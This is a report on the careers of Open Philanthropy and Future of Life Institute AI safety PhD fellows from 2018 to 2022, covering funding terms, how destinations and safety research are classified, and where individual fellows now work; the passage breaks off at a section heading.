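# Career outcomes of AI safety PhD fellows, and what the funding changed

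## The fellowships, their recipients and how outcomes are counted

AI safety PhD fellowships fund doctoral students in the hope that they will help make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Two of the largest are the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded to five classes of students between 2018 and 2022, and the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which the Future of Life Institute first awarded in 2022. Together they supported 51 people up to the class of 2025. The earliest fellows began receiving funding eight years ago, so there are now careers to study.

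A doctorate in computer science takes about five years, and someone has to pay for the student's tuition, rent, food, computing and research travel. Often a professor pays from a research grant and the student works on the grant's topic, or the university pays in exchange for teaching. A fellowship funds the student directly, which gives them more freedom to choose a topic and a supervisor. How much more is uncertain, because they still need a supervisor who cares about the topic.

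### The funders and their reasons

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises donors on where to give. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals. All five fellowship classes predate the name change and carry the old name.

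The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that makes grants and campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, including AI and nuclear weapons. Its fellowship is named after Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Gifts from Buterin and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu allowed FLI to open a $25 million grant programme, announced in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021). The programme focuses on existential risks, which are events that could kill everyone or permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential.

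Both funders began supporting doctorates because they were worried about AI. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who investigated the grants for Open Philanthropy's first four classes, described the risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a year before the first class. He distinguished misalignment risks, where AI systems fail to do reliably what people want, from strategic risks, which come from how influential actors react to the rise of advanced AI. Part of the case for funding work on these risks was that few others did. AI research was already a large and growing field, but most of it was not aimed at reducing them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Coefficient Giving also gives an economic explanation. Companies are rewarded quickly for making their systems more capable, while the risks are uncertain and distant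 and fall mostly on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety.

When few researchers work on a problem, a funder can use PhD fellowships to try to reach able ones while they are still choosing what to work on. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, the fellowship aims to support a small group of promising researchers and to build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. FLI wants a research community free of financial conflicts of interest, and its award now comes with a pledge about later jobs at AI companies.

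### What the money covers

The two awards are nearly the same size. Open Philanthropy's 2020 call offered full-time PhD students in any country tuition and fees, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 in research support each year (UCSB GradPost, *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications*, 2020). Funding ran from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, so a student chosen in the third year received at most three years of support. The 2021 call was slightly more flexible, offering up to five years of support with the possibility of renewal (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021).

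FLI also pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) gave the stipend as up to $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and adjusted to local conditions elsewhere. FLI's current terms include "a $10,000 fund" for research expenses but don't make clear whether it is yearly. *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the amount as $10,000 a year. If the fund is yearly, five years under either programme come to $250,000 before tuition. FLI also refunds shortlisted applicants the cost of applying to up to five PhD programmes.

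The funders differed more over who could apply. Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had other funding, provided that the mission and community appealed to them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes people about to start a doctorate, but it accepts existing PhD students only if they "would not otherwise have funding" for this kind of research (*Technical PhD Fellowships*). This difference matters when assessing what the money changed.

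### The classes

| Class | Fellows | Sum awarded | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 |
| Open Philanthropy 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 |
| Open Philanthropy 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | more than 380 |
| Open Philanthropy 2021 | 5 named (4 in the announcement's text) | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | 397 |
| Open Philanthropy 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | not stated |
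| FLI 2022 | 8 | not stated | almost 100, including postdoctoral applicants |
| FLI 2023 | 3 | not stated | not stated |
| FLI 2024 | 2 | not stated | not stated |
| FLI 2025 | 2 | not stated | not stated |

The sources for the 2021 row disagree. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* announces four fellows and about $1,000,000 but includes biographies of five: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures reports five fellows and about $1,300,000 for the same class. Open Philanthropy's list of its fellowship grants repeats the lower sum, and neither funder explains the mismatch. This report counts all five named fellows, which brings Open Philanthropy's total to 41.

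The sources also disagree, by a smaller amount, about 2018. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy calls all of its sums estimates because it could not know future tuition costs or exchange rates. Its five figures total $8.71 million, or $9.01 million with the larger figure for 2021.

Average funding per fellow ranged from about $167,000 in 2022 to about $291,000 in 2019. These averages don't represent the cost of a doctorate, because fellows joined at different points in their degrees. The 2022 class included several students who had not yet started and one, Adam Gleave, who was already in the fifth year. FLI also paid half the cost of five members of that class.

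Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 4 in 100 applicants in 2018 and about 1 in 80 in 2021. FLI's first round was much smaller. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*, reported almost 100 applications from 18 countries for the doctoral and postdoctoral awards combined. A panel of 25 academics picked eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, or about 1 in 11 applicants. FLI's higher acceptance rate does not mean it was less selective, because its call was narrower and people with no interest in existential risk had little reason to apply.

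Five fellows appear on both lists, and Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) split their funding equally. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* marks them with asterisks. They are Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy calls them "Postdoctoral" fellows of FLI, but Jones lists all five among FLI's PhD students, which fits their biographies. Open Philanthropy's list has 41 names and FLI's list for 2022 to 2025 has 15, so counting the five shared fellows once gives a total of 51.

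The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since revised its list, which now shows 17 technical PhD fellows, including a new class of 2026 made up of Joie Zhang, Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan. Duan was previously listed in the class of 2023, at Cambridge, and is now listed at Oxford. The 51 fellows counted here include Duan, based on the earlier list, but not Zhang and Thiergart, whose awards are too recent to have an outcome. The count also excludes FLI's postdoctoral fellows and the five recipients of its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, a separate award for research on relations between the two countries. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026, so there will be no class to add from that round. Cassidy Laidlaw, who deferred the start of an Open Philanthropy award until 2023, stays in the class of 2022.

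### What the funders asked of fellows

Open Philanthropy used the same four criteria in every class: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. Only the last concerns AI's consequences, and it requires no more than an interest in studying them. The 2020 call was open to students working on any topic within AI.

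Fellows had what Open Philanthropy called a "broad mandate" to think through which kinds of research would be most valuable, discuss this with like-minded students and professors, and then do whatever they judged most likely to improve the outcome of progress in AI. The mandate did not require them to do safety research. A fellow who spent five years making machine learning cheaper or lending algorithms fairer, believing the world would be better off for it, would have kept to the terms.

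FLI's terms are much narrower. It funds "AI existential safety research", which it defines as covering both analysis and technical work. The analysis examines the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research could reduce the risk. The technical work is research that could, if it succeeded, help people reduce the risk to extremely low levels, for instance by giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers. Work on keeping self-driving cars from colliding, or on making AI systems more competent in general, does not qualify unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

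The conditions continue after selection. According to a forum post by people in the programme, *Welcome to Apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, all of a student's advisers must confirm that they will support the student's work on existential safety, and so must any new adviser if the student changes advisers. First-year students, who often rotate between professors, need only one such professor. Continued funding depends on a progress report of about a page, which the fellow submits each July. But current graduate students may apply for the award to switch into the area, so even FLI did not require everyone to have a record in safety research.

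In 2018, Open Philanthropy also funded committed safety researchers through scholarships for two students, worth about $159,000 over two years. It described these as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Its descriptions of the AI Fellowship contain no similar phrase.

### Seven destinations

Tracking the careers of 51 fellows requires a rule for classifying jobs that two people would apply with the same result. Each fellow has one destination, which is their main job or position on a stated date, taken from a public professional page. Several categories use the term "frontier lab", which means a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

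| Destination | Who belongs there |
|---|---|
| Academic post | Professors, postdoctoral researchers and other research staff at universities and academic institutes |
| Safety or societal-impact team at a frontier lab | Staff on a team whose stated purpose is safety, alignment or the effects of AI on society |
| Other work at a frontier lab | All other staff of these companies, including those whose team is unknown |
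| Own company or other industry | Founders, and employees of any other business |
| Safety non-profit or government | Staff of non-profits that work on AI safety, and of public bodies |
| Still studying | Fellows who have not finished the doctorate, even if they are on an internship |
| Not found | Fellows whose present work no public professional page confirms |

The date matters because people in this field change jobs often, and a list that was right in January can be wrong by June. "Not found" matters because assuming that a fellow with an out-of-date website is still doing what it describes, or has left the field, would bias the result.

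A fellow's employer alone does not determine what they work on, so their research aim needs a separate entry. One assistant professor may study how to detect deception in language models while another studies how to train the same models faster. Safety research is research whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. This is somewhat wider than FLI's definition, since the harm need not be existential. Capabilities work is work whose main stated aim is to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper. Plenty of research is neither, and sometimes the aim is unclear, most often at frontier labs, where many staff publish a job title but not their team. The rule places these people under other work at a frontier lab, so the figure for safety teams is a minimum.

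A weakness of the test is that it relies on stated aims, and researchers can describe the same project as safety to one audience and as ordinary engineering to another. The alternative is to judge how each fellow's papers affect risk, but specialists disagree about that even for famous papers.

### Retention and entry

Counting how many fellows stayed in AI safety is the wrong way to judge Open Philanthropy's programme, because many of them were not working in safety to begin with. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme and was one of the two grant investigators for the 2020 class, corrected a writer about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that the fellows "are mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". The writer replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different, and set the programme aside.

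The biographies that Open Philanthropy published support her account, at least for the early classes. None of the seven 2018 fellows' biographies listed preventing serious harm from advanced AI as a research aim. Felix Berkenkamp perhaps came closest, with work on robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings. Noam Brown was building systems for strategic reasoning and had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top human players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* says that Aidan Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, while Smitha Milli wanted machine learning systems that were "more value-aligned". The 2020 class was similarly mixed. Dan Hendrycks was trying to identify the components of safe AI, and Cody Coleman was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce.

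By 2022 the balance had shifted toward AI alignment. Lauro Langosco listed it as a primary interest, and Erik Jenner wanted alignment techniques that would still work on arbitrarily powerful systems. The same class also included Daniel Kunin, who used tools from physics to model how neural networks learn.

Career outcomes need two measures, retention and entry. Retention is the share of fellows already doing safety research when funded who still do it later. Entry is the share of the other fellows who later move into it. Suppose a class of ten begins with three safety researchers, and some years later two of those three still do safety research and three of the other seven have started. Retention is two out of three, and entry is three out of seven. Half the class now does safety research, but reporting this as a 50% retention rate would count the three new entrants as people who stayed.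 It would also imply that the programme had lost five safety researchers, when it had lost one.

Retention is a better measure for FLI's fellows, since the award required safety research from the first day, although those who used it to switch fields count as entrants. In both programmes, a fellow's starting point is sometimes unclear, because a hundred-word biography is thin evidence of what a student cared about. Aditi Raghunathan, in the class of 2018, worked on making machine learning provably reliable in the presence of adversaries. Her work does not meet the definition of safety research because it had no stated aim of preventing serious harm from advanced systems, though many people would call it that.

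An invented fellow, Ana, shows how the entries fit together. Open Philanthropy selects her in 2019, when she describes her research as finding cheaper ways to train image classifiers, so her research aim at the start is capabilities work. In March 2026 her university lists her as an assistant professor, and she writes on her group's website that they build tests for deception in language models, to catch dangerous behaviour before companies release the models. She also advises a start-up one day a week, which does not count because it is not her main job. Her destination as of March 2026 is an academic post, and her research aim is safety research. She is a case of entry into safety research, and a careless count would wrongly include her in a retention figure.

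If she leaves in September for a frontier lab and gives her new position only as "member of technical staff", her destination becomes other work at a frontier lab, with the aim unclear. From that date she no longer counts toward the entry figure, even though she may be doing the same research as before. If she had instead taken down her university page without replacing it, she would be "not found".

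## Where the Open Philanthropy fellows of 2018 to 2020 went

Of the three earliest classes, only the 2018 class has a known destination for every fellow. Four of its seven fellows hold university posts and two do research at OpenAI. The seventh was working for the German engineering company Bosch in 2024, but no newer page confirms whether he is still there. None of the seven was found on a safety team at a frontier lab or at a safety non-profit.

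Destinations are confirmed for only three of the eight 2019 fellows and one of the ten 2020 fellows, which brings the total for all three classes to 11 of 25. The other 14 have not been looked up yet, so the count lists them separately from "not found".

| Fellow and class | Research interest when funded | First job after the PhD | Latest confirmed work | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan, 2018 | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Postdoc, Berkeley | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon; why AI models fail | Undated |
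| Chris Maddison, 2018 | Inference and optimisation for large, flexible models | Assistant professor, Toronto | Same post; how data shapes AI capabilities, AI for medicine and biology | Undated |
| Felix Berkenkamp, 2018 | Robots that learn safely | Not established | Research scientist, Bosch; safe reinforcement learning | 2024 |
| Jon Gauthier, 2018 | Computational models of how people learn and understand language | Postdoc, University of California, San Francisco | Same post; language and the brain | November 2025 or later |
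| Michael Janner, 2018 | Flexible, human-like problem solving | Not established | Researcher, OpenAI; language models and ChatGPT | April 2025 |
| Noam Brown, 2018 | Strategic reasoning with hidden information | Researcher, Meta | Researcher, OpenAI; systems of many AI agents | November 2026 |
| Ruth Fong, 2018 | Understanding the inner workings of neural networks | Teaching faculty, Princeton | Same post; interpretability | February 2026 |
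| Andrew Ilyas, 2019 | Robust and reliable learning systems | Stein Fellow, Stanford | Professor, Carnegie Mellon; predictable AI systems | Undated |
| Julius Adebayo, 2019 | Provably robust and reliable algorithms | Postdoc, Prescient Design | Co-founder, Guide Labs; interpretable AI models | Undated |
| Lydia T. Liu, 2019 | Reliable algorithms with good long-term social effects | Postdoc, Cornell | Assistant professor, Princeton; effects of algorithmic decisions | July 2024, with a later undated page |
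| Dami Choi, 2020 | Faster, more reliable and more interpretable training | Not established | Technical staff, Transluce | Undated |

Five of the 11 destinations come from undated pages, which are good evidence that someone took a job but weaker evidence that they still have it.

| Destination | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic post | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety or societal-impact team at a frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
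| Other work at a frontier lab | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Own company or other industry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety non-profit or government | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Still studying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not yet searched for | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| All fellows | 7 | 8 | 10 | 25 |

Two of these placements are uncertain. Chris Maddison counts as an academic because he describes himself as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. But his CV also includes a job as senior research scientist at DeepMind from 2018 to the present, and the university lists him as on leave. If DeepMind were his main job, the academic total would fall to five and the frontier-lab total would rise to three. A strict reader could move Felix Berkenkamp to "not found", since his last confirmed job is two years old.

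Five fellows have a first job on record that differs from their latest one. Raghunathan, Ilyas and Liu stayed in universities, each moving from a short research appointment to a professorship. Adebayo moved from one company to another. Brown left Meta for OpenAI, which counts as a change of destination only if Meta's research lab was not a frontier lab when he worked there. For these five, a count of destinations taken a year after graduation would have been almost the same as the current one. This is some evidence that the younger classes can be judged early, though five people are very few and a postdoc is the usual route to a professorship anyway.

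### The other fourteen

The missing fellows could change the totals a lot. Depending on where they went, between six and 20 of the 25 took academic posts. No fellow is known to have joined a safety team at a frontier lab, but that result describes the class of 2018 and is almost no evidence about the class of 2020, because nine of that class's ten members have no recorded destination yet.

The 14 missing fellows are also unlikely to resemble the 11 in the table. The biographies Open Philanthropy published when it made the awards show that several of the 14 started closer to safety research than anyone in the table. In the class of 2020, Dan Hendrycks was building tests of how well a model's behaviour matches human values, and Leqi Liu wanted systems that could infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Smitha Milli, in the class of 2019, was working on a harder version of that problem,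 in which people act irrationally or change their behaviour to influence the system. Siddharth Karamcheti hoped to build agents that understand language, work alongside people and act safely in different surroundings.

Ethan Perez's project is harder to classify, because a reader in 2020 could have taken it for safety research or for an attempt to make models smarter. He was developing algorithms that might one day answer questions that people cannot. The usual way to train a model is to show it correct answers, which is impossible when nobody knows them, so he was looking for other training methods. His biography does not mention safety, but anyone who has to supervise an AI system more capable than themselves has the same problem.

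Three more fellows worked on fairness, reliability or interpretability. Frances Ding wanted machine learning to have equitable effects and to cope with people who adapt to it. Peter Henderson was studying robust decision-making and the use of machine learning in government and law. Pratyusha Kalluri, in the class of 2019, was looking for conceptual reasoning inside models. Open Philanthropy linked this work to her hope for "a more radical and equitable AI future".

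The remaining six had more general interests. Aidan Gomez and Cody Coleman worked on scale and cost. Max Simchowitz studied learning problems that unfold over time, Clare Lyle studied the theory of why models generalise, and Alex Tamkin studied systems that learn without labelled examples. Stanislav Fort worked on both the science of deep learning and its applications in physics, including X-ray astronomy and quantum computing.

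Most of the 11 fellows with a known destination still work on something close to what they described when they applied. If the same is true of the other 14, safety researchers make up a larger share of all 25 fellows than of these 11.

### The six in universities

Raghunathan has had the most direct career path. She was a second-year student at Stanford when she won the award, and was already working on provable reliability against adversaries. The standard attack is the adversarial example, an input that someone has adjusted to make a model fail. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier misidentify an object. "Provable" means the researcher supplies a mathematical guarantee, for instance that no change below a certain size will change the model's output.

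Aditi Raghunathan finished her doctorate in 2021, was a postdoc at Berkeley and then became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. Her thesis won a Stanford prize. Her research has since broadened from deliberate attacks to failures of every kind. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* she calls current systems brittle, citing a self-driving car that meets unexpected roadworks and a medical system whose patients or equipment change. More recently, Schmidt Sciences quoted her on models' tendency to find and exploit shortcuts. She aims to find the root causes of failures in frontier models and improve their reliability and safety, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a profile by the machine learning podcast TWIML.

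Raghunathan's funders treat this as safety work. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports her through its AI2050 programme, lists her project under "AI safety and security". Open Philanthropy recommended $343,235 over three years for her group's research on adversarial examples, after earlier support in August 2021, and placed the grant in its focus area of risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's label is weak evidence, because it put all of its AI fellowships in that focus area, including the one for Brown, who was teaching computers to play poker. Raghunathan's own words are better evidence, but they are borderline, because she mentions safety and frontier models but describes accidents that could happen with quite ordinary systems.

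When Open Philanthropy chose Andrew Ilyas, he was a first-year student at MIT interested in robust learning systems and the principles behind them. In 2024 he took up a Stein Fellowship, a research and teaching post in Stanford's statistics department. Stanford's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* describes his plan as finding general principles for predictable, reliable machine learning, so that the analysts who use it can trust their results. An applied statistician might describe their work the same way, so whether his counts as AI safety can depend on who is classifying it.

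Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas* lists Ilyas as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and includes his answer to why he cares about existential safety. He says that unpredictable AI systems are becoming more capable and influential, and that making them predictable is fundamental to a good long-term outcome for humanity. He also argues that his early work on adversarial examples was already about alignment. The classifiers he studied used their data in a valid way, but not as people do, so they failed where no person would. He calls this "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem".

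Ilyas does safety research, judging by his stated aims, but someone who had read only the Stanford announcement would have said he doesn't. The FLI question invited the answer he gave, but his answer is specific and fits what he worked on.

Lydia T. Liu has also kept to her subject. According to her 2019 biography, she was interested in the long-term social impact of learning algorithms and in how their effects differ between people. After a postdoc in a group on AI, policy and practice at Cornell, she joined Princeton in January 2024. Her research there concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a student will graduate or a defendant will reoffend (Schwarz, 2024, *Lydia Liu, an expert on the social impacts of machine learning*). Wrong predictions can seriously harm these people, but the systems that make them are often simple, and the problem does not depend on AI becoming more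 advanced.

Ruth Fong, also at Princeton, is a lecturer, and teaching introductory courses is a large part of her job. She joined in 2021, the year after finishing at Oxford. She researches interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a trained model. According to Princeton's page *Ruth Fong*, her work includes designing models that are easier to understand from the start and finding and correcting models' failures. This is very close to what she proposed in 2018. She now also publishes on education, including a February 2026 paper, listed by Princeton, on how generative AI relates to students' behaviour and learning in a machine learning course.

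Jon Gauthier is the clearest example of a fellow who went into another science. When he received the award, he wrote on his website that he and Open Philanthropy would collaborate on more interpretable and robust systems for understanding language, and on discussion of the risks of AI. Some of his later papers match that description. One, written with Koustuv Sinha and others, studied robustness by testing whether language models can still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when other text comes first. Random text made little difference. When the preceding sentences had the same structure as the test sentence, the models did significantly better if those sentences were grammatical and significantly worse if they were not. The paper won an award at a leading conference in 2023.

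In September 2023 he joined a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where he studies how the brain represents language. He still examines the inner workings of neural networks, and in one of his 2025 papers he studied what speech models have learned about the sounds and forms of words. His techniques overlap with those of interpretability research, but his stated purpose is to explain human behaviour and brain activity, so his work falls outside safety research.

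When his fellowship began, Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind as well as a student at Oxford, and he had been a founding member of the project that produced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He was then interested in mathematical tools for building larger and more flexible models. He now wants to understand how the structure of real-world data gives rise to new abilities in AI systems, and to build models for medicine and biology that can learn from less data. The first goal is basic science that could inform either safety or capabilities work, and the second is capabilities work.

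### The two at OpenAI

Noam Brown's work has probably done more than any other fellow's to change what AI systems can do. By 2018 he had created Libratus, the poker program. Poker is hard for computers because players have to reason about hidden cards and possible bluffs. At Meta he helped develop CICERO, which reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. TEDAI's speaker biography, *Noam Brown*, also credits him with Pluribus, which extended Libratus's success from two-player to multiplayer poker.

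Brown then joined OpenAI and became one of the main early contributors to o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*), he explained that these models do better the longer they think, but very long waits are impractical. His current research has many copies of a model, or agents, work on a problem at once. This loses some efficiency because no single agent has all the information, but it produces an answer much sooner.

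A week before the interview, OpenAI had announced that one of these systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The system used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Patel estimated that one person, working normal hours, would need about 4,000 years to do that much thinking.

Brown's later work continues the doctoral research that Open Philanthropy funded, since his 2018 biography was already about reasoning among several agents. It is also capabilities work on the plainest reading of the definition. He talks about safety too, and part of the interview was about how anyone would know that AI systems are aligned before using them to automate AI research, but the rule is based on the main aim of a person's job. In late November 2026 he was still at OpenAI and was advising promising students to join AI labs before finishing their degrees, according to Radar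 Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*.

Less is public about Michael Janner. In 2018, when he was about to start at Berkeley, he wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do, by combining simple parts in new ways. By April 2025 he was describing his work at OpenAI as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. The purpose of that work is unclear from this description, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can teach it to write better code or to refuse dangerous requests. His destination is therefore other work at a frontier lab, with the aim unclear.

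Three fellows in this small group had already worked at a big AI lab, and none of them now gives a frontier lab as their main employer. Maddison came to the fellowship from DeepMind and has kept his link with it. Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI, and Choi had spent a year at Google. The biographies of Brown and Janner mentioned no work at an AI lab.

### Two companies and a non-profit

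As a student at MIT, Julius Adebayo wanted to develop algorithms with provable guarantees about privacy, bias and performance on data unlike their training data. He had studied interpretability during an earlier degree. After his doctorate, he says, he spent 2022 and 2023 as a postdoc at Prescient Design, a company research group that applies machine learning to drug design. He then co-founded Guide Labs, a business based on one of his research interests.

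Many interpretability researchers try to work out what a finished model is doing. Guide Labs argues that this often fails. It says that if developers train a model only to score well on a narrow measure, the explanations they later extract are mostly unrelated to how the model makes decisions, and may mislead people who rely on them. The company instead builds models that are interpretable from the outset. According to an MIT News summary of press coverage, it has released a language model that can trace each piece of text it produces to its origins in the training data.

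If that works well, it could help people catch a dangerous model or help a bank explain why it refused a loan. Guide Labs says it wants people to be able to understand, steer and debug AI systems, and it calls itself "product-focused". Concern about serious harm from advanced AI is one possible reason for wanting this, but the company doesn't give it as the main one in its description.

Berkenkamp's work at Bosch raises a similar question about the word "safe". A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes try things that damage it or hurt someone. His doctoral research was on algorithms, with theoretical guarantees, that let a robot explore while respecting physical limits. According to Bosch's *Our People*, he was interested there in using a system's own uncertainty to make better decisions, so that it learns from less data and breaks fewer constraints while learning. This continues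 his doctoral research, and Bosch has an obvious commercial reason to pay for it.

Dami Choi is the only fellow so far to have gone to a safety non-profit. When she won the award, she was a student at Toronto, looking for ways to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable. She had previously worked on speeding up training at Google. She is now on the technical staff of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems. Of the three goals in her original biography, interpretability is the closest to Transluce's work.

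Choi's supervisors at Toronto were David Duvenaud and Maddison, so a 2018 fellow helped to train a 2020 fellow. Maddison lists six former doctoral students. Two of them, Choi and Daniel Johnson, work at Transluce, though Johnson was not an Open Philanthropy fellow. The other four went to Huawei, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and two AI start-ups, Magic and Thinking Machines. Choi may have joined Transluce partly because of the fellowship or her research group, or for unrelated reasons.

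### How many do safety research

The answer for these 11 fellows ranges from two to seven, depending on how a reader treats robustness, interpretability and fairness.

| What counts as safety research | Fellows added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Work tied explicitly to serious harm from advanced AI, or done at a safety non-profit | Ilyas, Choi | 2 of 11 |
| Robustness and safe learning as well | Raghunathan, Berkenkamp | 4 of 11 |
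| Interpretability as well | Fong, Adebayo | 6 of 11 |
| Fairness and social impact as well | Lydia T. Liu | 7 of 11 |

Even the total in the first row is generous. It includes Choi because of her employer's purpose, since the only public description of her job there is a title. If her aim were marked as unclear, the total would be one.

Ilyas makes the best argument for including robustness, which is that a system that fails in strange ways under unfamiliar conditions is a small version of what people fear from advanced AI, so techniques that fix it may carry over. One reason to leave robustness out is that companies want so much of the work for ordinary commercial reasons. Bosch needs robots that don't break themselves, and would presumably pay for the research even if nobody worried about superhuman AI. Part of the case for philanthropy in this area was that companies spend too little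 on it, so research that a company already wants is a poor fit.

Interpretability has a stronger claim to count as safety work. If researchers could read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, they could detect deception without relying on the model's own account of itself. But neither Fong nor Adebayo describes their work in those terms. Liu's fairness research clearly aims to prevent harm, but the narrower counts exclude it because they cover only harm from advanced systems. Readers who disagree with that restriction will prefer the last row.

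The same definition also has to apply to the fellows' starting points, where the choice of definition has a larger effect. On the narrow definition, none of the 11 was doing safety research when Open Philanthropy chose them, so retention can't be measured, and entry is two out of 11. On the widest definition, seven were already doing it: Raghunathan, Berkenkamp, Fong, Ilyas, Adebayo, Liu and Choi. The same seven count today, so retention is seven out of seven and entry is zero out of four.

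The programme's apparent effect therefore depends on how the field is defined. Under the narrow definition, the programme took in people from outside the field, and a couple of them moved into it. Under the wide definition, it picked people who were already in the field, and all of them stayed, so it brought in nobody new. Using the narrow definition for the fellows' past work and the wide one for their present work would give seven entrants out of 11, but that figure is high only because the definition changes.

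Brown, Janner, Maddison and Gauthier are outside safety research in every row. Of the four, only Gauthier might have started in it, if his own note about interpretable and robust language systems counts for more than the biography Open Philanthropy published, which is mainly about how people acquire language. The widest count would then start with eight safety researchers, and Gauthier would be the one who left, for neuroscience.

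## Where the Open Philanthropy fellows of 2021 and 2022 went

Four of the five 2021 fellows have a known job. Two became professors, one works at Anthropic and one runs a company that rents out computing power. The fifth, Collin Burns, was appointed to lead a US government AI centre in April 2026 but lost the job within days, and no later job is on record.

Nobody has yet looked up eight of the 11 fellows in the class of 2022: Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang and Zhijing Jin. As with the earlier classes, they are counted separately from "not found". Of the other three, Adam Gleave runs an AI safety non-profit, Usman Anwar was still a doctoral student in 2024, and Cassidy Laidlaw was publishing research in 2025 but has no confirmed position.

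The table covers the eight fellows with some later record. An asterisk marks a fellow whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-funded.

| Fellow and class | Research interest when funded | Doctorate | Latest confirmed work | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns, 2021 | Trustworthy AI that is aligned with human values | Berkeley; degree not confirmed | Not found since losing a federal post | April 2026 |
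| Jared Quincy Davis, 2021 | Applying advanced machine learning to complex real-world systems | Stanford, year not given | Founder and chief executive, Mithril | August 2025 or later |
| Jesse Mu, 2021 | Using language to make models more interpretable | Stanford, 2023 | Technical staff, Anthropic | Undated |
| Meena Jagadeesan, 2021 | Economic and social effects of machine learning | Berkeley; still a candidate in April 2025 | Assistant professor, University of Pennsylvania | Undated |
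| Tan Zhi-Xuan, 2021 | Inferring human goals and values | MIT, 2025 | Assistant professor, National University of Singapore | October 2025 |
| Adam Gleave, 2022 | Value learning and robustness | Berkeley, 2023 | Co-founder and chief executive, FAR AI | Undated |
| Cassidy Laidlaw, 2022 | Aligning AI systems with human values | Berkeley; degree not confirmed | Not found; papers on alignment | 2025 |
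| Usman Anwar*, 2022 | Human-aligned AI that learns from people | Cambridge; unfinished in 2024 | Doctoral student | 2024 |

| Destination | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic post | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety or societal-impact team at a frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other work at a frontier lab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Own company or other industry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety non-profit or government | 0 | 1 | 1 |
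| Still studying | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not found | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not yet searched for | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All fellows | 5 | 11 | 16 |

Anwar's entry is the most likely of these to be out of date. He was already a doctoral student in April 2022, so he may well have finished by now, whereas a two-year-old record of a job has a fair chance of still being right.

### Who already worked on alignment

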